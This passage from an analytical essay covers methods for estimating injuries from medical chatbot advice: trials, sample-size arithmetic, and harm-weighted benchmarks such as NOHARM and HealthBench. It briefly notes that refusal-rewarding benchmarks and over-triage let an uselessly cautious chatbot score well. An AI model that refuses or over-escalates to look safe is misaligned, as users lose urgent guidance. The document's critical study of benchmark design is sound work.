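When a chatbot goes offline, everyone who would have used it has to do something else, regardless of their symptoms or character. Researchers could therefore compare hospital arrivals during an outage with arrivals at the same hours in other weeks to estimate the chatbot's net effect without the confounding that affects a case-control study.

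The effect of an outage would be hard to detect because most patients never use a chatbot. Suppose 5% of heart attack patients would consult one first, and an outage makes one in ten of them arrive late when they otherwise wouldn't. If 10% of all patients normally arrive late, the outage raises the share to 10.5%. Detecting that change reliably would take about 58,000 heart attacks during outages and as many in normal periods. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the number of American heart attacks at 1,242,000 a year, so nationwide outages would have to last about 17 days in total.

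A launch lasts longer, and a country that gets a product late can serve as a comparison. But people adopt a new product gradually, and flu seasons, hospital staffing and rival chatbots change over the same months. Both designs are better suited to frequent outcomes, such as emergency visits for minor complaints, than to rare injuries.

### Trials with real patients

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly assigned real patients' access to a chatbot and linked its logs to hospital records, which are two of the things a harm estimate needs. The month-long trial took place in summer 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For 12,498 online appointments, half the patients received a link to the chatbot about a day before their visit.

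Access to the chatbot made patients 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test. The chatbot's advice, as recorded in the logs, may explain why. It recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them, but attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics. Fewer prescriptions may be an improvement in a country where doctors overprescribe, but Chen and colleagues can't rule out that some patients went without a medicine they needed.

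The only health outcome measured was whether patients returned to the same hospital within two weeks. The return rate was 1.2 percentage points lower among patients with chatbot access, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Chen and colleagues don't interpret this as better health, since better-prepared patients may have felt less need to return. They didn't count injuries. The trial also couldn't show whether chatbots keep sick people from seeking care, because everyone in it had already booked an appointment.

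Low use made the trial less able to detect an effect. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access, so any effect on users shrinks to about a sixth when researchers compare the full groups. The required sample grows with the square of that reduction, so such a trial needs about 34 times as many participants as one in which everybody uses the chatbot.

A chatbot could also do harm by making people doubt good advice from someone else, a route to injury that the chain leaves out. In the trial, patients with access said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered the survey.

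In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Barr (2026) reports a trial with 802 American adults in the Google Health app. It compared a chatbot designed to prepare people for a doctor's visit with a minimally prompted chatbot built on the same model. Participants felt better prepared with the first, but the trial didn't measure clinical outcomes. Since both groups used a chatbot, it also couldn't estimate net harm compared with using no chatbot.

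### How many conversations a study has to follow

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the rate of conversations that need to be stopped is zero.

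If every conversation carries the same risk p, the chance of seeing no events in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small risks, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the limit is approximately 3/n.

| Conversations followed, with no injuries | 95% upper limit on injuries per million |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 |
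| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 103,000 | 29 |

The 100 AMIE conversations are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, but this is the rate of conversations a physician would stop, not the rate of injuries. Clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. After each chat, the supervising physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Reiter notes that in three cases the supervisor added safety information or corrected minor mistakes. People who use a chatbot alone at home have none of this protection.

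To exclude the worked estimate of 29 injuries per million, researchers would have to follow about 103,000 conversations and find no injuries. One injury would raise the upper limit on the injury rate to 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations, and the required number to about 164,000. They would also have to trace nearly everyone. If they lost touch with 1% of the 103,000, three injuries among those 1,030 people would match the rate they were trying to exclude.

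A company could reduce the work by following up only emergencies. In the worked estimate, all 29 injuries come from 10,000 emergencies, so following up about 1,030 emergencies would provide as much information as following up 103,000 symptom conversations of all kinds. The company would still have to find the emergencies, and those it misses may be the unclear ones, in which wrong advice is most likely.

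### What linked records still can't show

Linking chatbot logs to health records is becoming easier. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI expanded access to a feature that connects users' medical records to ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's Claude can also connect to some users' records. If users agreed to the research and kept their records connected, these companies could compare the chatbots' advice with later diagnoses, much as researchers in England have done for NHS 111 calls. People who connect their records may be sicker or better organized than other users, so the findings might not apply to everyone.

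Even complete records wouldn't show which injuries the advice caused. Suppose one in ten people with an emergency suffers a serious injury whatever advice they get. Among 103,000 conversations there would be about 1,030 emergencies and roughly 100 serious injuries, about three of them caused by wrong advice. Record linkage would find all the injuries but wouldn't identify those three. The 3/n rule applies only when a study finds no events, so using it here requires separating the injuries caused by wrong advice from the rest, which would otherwise count as events.

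Reviewers could read each conversation alongside the user's medical record and judge whether earlier care would have helped. They would often disagree, as experts did about telephone calls from people with chest discomfort, and they would still have to guess whether the person would have sought care without the chatbot. Asking users, before the chatbot answers, what they plan to do would replace part of that guess with data. Comparing users with people who never asked a chatbot is less reliable, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the Sichuan trial, patients who chose to use the chatbot were younger and more often employed than those who didn't.

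A randomized trial avoids the guess, but it has to be very large. In the worked estimate, there are 81 fewer serious injuries per million conversations with the chatbot than without it. With a background rate of 1,000 injuries per million, detecting that difference would take about 2.3 million conversations in each group, or about 21,000 emergencies in each group if researchers could limit the trial to emergencies.

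Companies could run a more practical trial by randomly giving users one of two versions of the same chatbot. For example, one version might always end its advice with a list of symptoms that require an ambulance. The trial could measure the share of people with an emergency who delay seeking care, because delay is far more common than injury. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,500 emergencies in each group. The analyst would then multiply the difference by the added risk of injury from delay. This would show which version leads to fewer injuries, but not whether either is safer than having no chatbot.

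## Weighting benchmarks by harm

Counting injuries directly requires following thousands of emergencies, and developers release new models faster than anyone could finish such a study, so they will keep relying on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Most medical benchmarks score correctness, so a chatbot loses the same number of points for every wrong answer. To score potential injury, designers have to consider what a patient would do or fail to do because of the answer, and how much harm could result. A chatbot would then lose almost no points for naming the wrong virus for a cold, but would fail if it recognized a heart attack and didn't say to call an ambulance.

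### NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the most detailed benchmark of this kind in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and revised it in 2026. They started with 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists. They kept 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists chose ten alterations that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an extra illness in the patient's history. This produced 1,000 variants.

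The answer key lists actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians reduced the proposals to 4,249. Three physicians then independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission, which is mild at 7, moderate at 8 and severe at 9. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the doctor shouldn't take it, so recommending it is a harm of commission, which is most severe at 1. Recommending or leaving out an action rated 4 to 6 counts as neither kind of harm.

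An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. This rule keeps one physician's overestimate from inflating the results, but it also classifies some severe errors as moderate. If each physician had a 90% chance of recognizing a truly severe error, and they judged independently, all three would recognize it only 73% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four search-based tools made for clinicians. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools did best. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these omissions may result from the grading method, since the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

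Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Inaction can only cause harm by omission, so these were the cases with an action that all three physicians thought dangerous to leave out. In the other 63%, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. This makes the worst model's 24.6% severe error rate look worse. If four-fifths of those errors were omissions, the model left out a vital action in about half of the cases that had one.

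All of these questions come from doctors rather than patients. In one, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue treatment. A patient at home can't order a blood test, so a chatbot that doesn't mention one may do no harm, but the patient needs to know when to go to hospital. The cases are also mostly puzzling rather than urgent. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their harm rates as real-world event rates, and an analyst shouldn't use 24.6% as P(W | C) for people who ask a chatbot about symptoms.

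The same paper reports a randomized study of 101 American physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than those of leading models working alone. The transcripts show that physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's. The scoring may favor the models because it rewards completeness and uses a list of actions that was first generated by language models. The study also scored only written plans and did not measure patients' health.

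### What the weights decide

NOHARM's main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. It combines the weighted share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate with the weighted share of appropriate actions that the model recommended.

Wu and colleagues chose these weights to keep the ranking of models stable, rather than deriving them from what happened to patients. They tried many combinations and used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, to measure how much the ranking changed when they moved the weights one step. They then chose the lowest weights that reached 0.95. Stability is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't make the weights right. A weight of 1,000 for severe errors would probably give stable rankings too, because almost nothing else would affect the scores. With 20 models, a tau of 0.95 also still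 allows about five of the 190 pairs to swap places.

A simple sum of weighted errors shows how a swap can happen. Suppose model A makes 10 mild errors and 2 severe ones, while model B makes 30 mild errors and 1 severe one. Lower scores are better:

| | Mild errors | Severe errors | Score at 10 per severe error | Score at 24 | Score at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 30 | 58 | 410 |
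| Model B | 30 | 1 | 40 | 54 | 230 |

B is safer than A only if a severe error counts as more than 20 mild ones. The chosen weight is 24, which makes B safer, but a modest reduction to below 20 would reverse the result.

The last column uses the earlier rough estimate that waiting at home with a heart attack takes away as much healthy life as about 200 needless hospital visits. 24 would be far too low if missed heart attacks were typical severe errors and needless visits were typical mild ones. But many severe errors are probably less likely to injure anyone than a missed heart attack, and nobody has worked out the average.

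### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is better known and closer to what patients ask. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, marks which ones an answer meets. The points are a kind of severity weight, but answers also earn them for clear and complete writing. Because HealthBench adds the points together, an answer that loses ten points for dangerous advice can regain them with a good explanation.

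Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found disagreement in 22.5% of cases overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Fuller cases would therefore make the marking more consistent, but they would be less like real users' short messages.

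GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another, but Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that this is weak evidence of accuracy. In 5,105 judgments of whether an answer was factually correct, GPT-4.1 and both physicians all agreed 66% of the time. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the other cases, it was 66% accurate and the physicians were about 88% accurate. If it was right in all of them, it was 100% accurate and the physicians 79%. The data fit both possibilities because HealthBench's only record of what was true is the physicians' opinions.

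A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 conversations started by medical professionals, so, like NOHARM, it doesn't test questions from patients. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the benchmark's criteria bundle several requirements together. If one criterion requires an answer to recommend an ambulance, name the likely condition and suggest a follow-up appointment, an answer that omits only the appointment fails just as one that omits the ambulance does. Splitting such criteria into equally weighted parts changed the scores even though the answers and the grader stayed the same. A harm score would also need to give the ambulance the most weight, because omitting it could do the most harm.

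*IatroBench* (2026), by contrast, gives each answer one score for what it leaves out and another for what it gets dangerously wrong. It then multiplies the omission score by a weight for the scenario, from 1.0 where caution is the right response to 4.0 for emergencies in which minutes count. The researchers set these weights by hand too, but their main findings held without them.

A useless chatbot can look safe if a benchmark leaves out the harm caused by omitted advice. PatientSafetyBench, as described in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), has 466 patient questions and a harm scale from 1 to 5. A refusal or a redirection to something safe gets a 1, the best score. A chatbot that refused every question would therefore get a perfect score, even if some users needed to be told that their symptoms were an emergency.

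### Language models as judges of harm

Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers have a language model rate the harm. Kempermann and colleagues had their model combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, as did Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. In principle, this is closer to expected harm than a count of errors. But the model estimates both quantities without any outcome data, and nobody has checked whether users who receive answers it rates as riskier are injured more often.

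Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Such figures can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of answers are safe, a judge that labels every answer safe agrees with the experts 90% of the time but misses every unsafe answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, the judge agreed with human raters 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge caught over 90% of the harmful replies, so the low kappa suggests that it also labeled many harmless ones as harmful.

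Judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four language-model judges approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did. Since the direction of the bias varies by task, a single correction factor can't remove it.

Agreement on severity also depends on the type of error. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three model judges on 1,200 answers using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their severity ratings reached 0.71 for doses and 0.66 for urgency, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medicines. The agreement on doses and urgency is encouraging for triage, although three models can agree and all be wrong.

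*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) tried to solve the problem with a panel of five models. One small language model answered 3,000 questions from three medical datasets, and the panel, which included that model, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. The paper called an answer "Critical" if the panel's median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. This rule flagged 13.4% of answers to US medical licensing questions, 9.0% of answers to Indian entrance-exam questions and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts.

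These percentages are weak evidence about injuries. The seven kinds of harm are informational, social, psychological, autonomy, economic, privacy and epistemic, so bodily injury has no category of its own. The judges' instructions described scores up to 0.5 as acceptable, yet a median of 0.4 was enough for a "Critical" verdict. No physician checked the verdicts, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say that one of their worked examples may be a false alarm. They also combine the seven medians into an overall score using hand-set weights, including 0.25 for informational harm and 0.20 for social harm, but the weights don't affect the "Critical" label.

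The five judges' scores correlated weakly to moderately, with pairwise correlations from 0.23 to 0.53. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also cite a study by Nasser in which agreement among language-model judges was close to zero (an alpha of 0.042). Taking the median protects against one judge's outlying score, but not against a mistake that most of the judges share. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison with clinicians in which the best of five judges matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges' scores helped little.

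NOHARM's approach looks more promising. Physicians decide in advance how harmful each action is, and the language model only identifies which actions an answer contains. On that narrower task, the model agreed with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

### Pricing both triage errors

If a benchmark deducts points only for under-triage, a chatbot can get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital. Using such a score to train or choose models will push developers toward over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

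Decision analysts put both errors on one scale with a measure called net benefit, which *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) credits to Vickers and Elkin (2006):

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, TP is the number of emergencies sent to hospital, and FP is the number of people sent needlessly. Sending someone is worthwhile when their probability of having an emergency is above the threshold t, which is determined by how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. If it is ten times worse, t is 1/11 and t/(1 − t) is 1/10, so ten needless visits offset the benefit of catching one emergency.

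The table applies this to 10,000 symptom conversations, of which 100 are emergencies. The selective chatbot has the same error rates as before: it misses 15% of emergencies and needlessly sends 5% of everyone else to emergency care. The cautious chatbot misses 5% and needlessly sends 20%. The figures for people's own judgment come from the laypeople in the 2022 analysis by Kopka and colleagues. Net benefit is measured in emergencies caught per 10,000 conversations.

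| Strategy | Emergencies sent | Needless visits | Net benefit if a miss is 10 times worse | Net benefit if a miss is 200 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send everybody | 100 | 9,900 | −890 | 51 |
| People's own judgment | 68 | 990 | −31 | 63 |
| Selective chatbot | 85 | 495 | 36 | 83 |
| Cautious chatbot | 95 | 1,980 | −103 | 85 |

If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless visit, only the selective chatbot is better than sending nobody. The cautious chatbot becomes the better of the two when the ratio reaches about 149. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick check. A test beats sending nobody if the share of emergencies among the people it sends is above the threshold, which is 9% at a ratio of 10 to 1. That share is 15% for the selective chatbot and 5% for the cautious one.

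The last column also shows a limit of using a fixed ratio. At 200 to 1, sending everybody to hospital looks better than sending nobody, because 1% of the conversations are emergencies and the threshold is about 0.5%. But the ratio of 200 left out crowding and money. If 9,900 healthy people arrived for every 100 sick ones, hospitals couldn't treat the sick promptly, and each additional needless visit would do more harm than the last.

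Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, applied this reasoning to the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and separately asked for a recommendation. Comparing the two shows how much weight the model's recommendations implicitly give to a missed emergency relative to a needless referral. In the earlier test, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the clear emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. The more capable models in the new test caught 94% to 100% and needlessly sent 12% to 28%. The implied weights varied between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

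The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reported to be behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless visit. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies. They conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against sending people to hospital. However, needless visits did not increase, as they should have if only the preference had changed. The original decisions were therefore also inconsistent with the model's own probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues partly acknowledge. The clear emergencies also come from the same four vignettes as before.

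They recommend testing models with several stated error weightings, not only with the default. A product for patients still needs a separate score for the default, because few people with chest pain will begin by specifying how to weigh different errors.

### Changes to benchmarks, and the objections

Designers could replace hand-set weights with weights calculated from outcome data, multiplying the added risk of injury from each error by the years of healthy life lost to that injury. Kaul and Khurshid examined a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found only 16 reusable treatment benchmarks that used real patients' outcomes. Trials can supply weights for delayed heart attack treatment or stopping warfarin, but not for most of NOHARM's 4,249 actions. Records of ordinary care cover more actions but are prone to confounding. Kaul and Khurshid propose a gradual shift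 over several years, which seems realistic. A benchmark could start with outcome-based weights for the most dangerous conditions and use a range of weights for the rest.

The overall score should also reflect the mix of cases that users actually bring to chatbots. Companies keep their logs private, but if a benchmark publishes its results by condition, anyone with better data on users can reweight them later. Breaking results down also reveals weaknesses that an average hides. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, average accuracy on fixed-answer questions was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, but 29 points lower in Zulu.

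Results by condition require many more cases than most benchmarks have. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but these include 11 versions of each case, and a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at 0.5 to 0.85, so the tasks contain about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases, or 12 to 18 per specialty. A model with no severe errors in 18 independent cases could still have a true severe-error rate of 15%.

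Testers could also ask each question repeatedly and count only the worst answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores fall by a third in the worst case. However, the result depends on how many times the testers ask. If 5% of answers to a question are dangerous, the worst of 16 will be dangerous 56% of the time, although users still face only a 5% risk of a dangerous answer each time they ask. The average over runs is therefore the right number for estimating injuries. The worst answer is more useful for finding faults, since a dangerous answer that appears once in 16 runs will reach many people if millions ask.

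A more ambitious change is to score what people do after reading the answer. Both NOHARM's randomized study and the trial by Bean and colleagues found that users didn't get the full benefit of the good advice a model could give. But recruiting people for every new model is slow and expensive, and simulated users are a poor substitute. Developers could test chatbots with real users on a smaller set of dangerous cases, and repeat the test when a new version changes how the chatbot asks questions or words its advice.

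NOHARM's "do nothing" comparison is a start toward a no-chatbot baseline, but it sets a low bar because a doctor who writes to a specialist is already taking action. The physicians who used ordinary references are a fairer comparison. For a patient benchmark, the equivalent is laypeople who answer the same cases unaided and are scored by the same rules. This baseline would still be more realistic than "do nothing", although critics can fairly object that volunteers reading about a stranger's chest pain don't behave like people who have it.

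Scores should be published with their uncertainty. Wu and colleagues give intervals that reflect the choice of cases, but a full range would also account for the choice of weights, judge and physicians who wrote the answer key. If these wider ranges leave most models tied, as developers may object, then the current leaderboard order reflects the designers' choices more than any difference in safety.

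### The case for plain error rates

Not weighting at all is a reasonable option. Anyone can understand and check a report that a chatbot missed 33 of 64 emergencies, whereas a weighted score depends on judgments that few readers will see. A developer could also pick weights that favor its own product. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench on similar grounds, because people set the importance of each criterion "without a transparent rationale", but it proposes deriving the criteria from medical guidelines rather than dropping weights.

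Plain error rates are weighted too, since they treat every error as equally bad. By that measure model A, with 12 errors, looks far safer than model B, with 31, even though A makes twice as many severe ones. Benchmark designers can better address the worry about transparency by publishing the number of errors at each level of severity, separately for omission and commission, next to any weighted score. They can also publish the weight for severe errors at which two models score equally. For A and B it is 20, so a reader who thinks a severe error is worse than 20 mild ones can choose B without trusting anyone else's formula.
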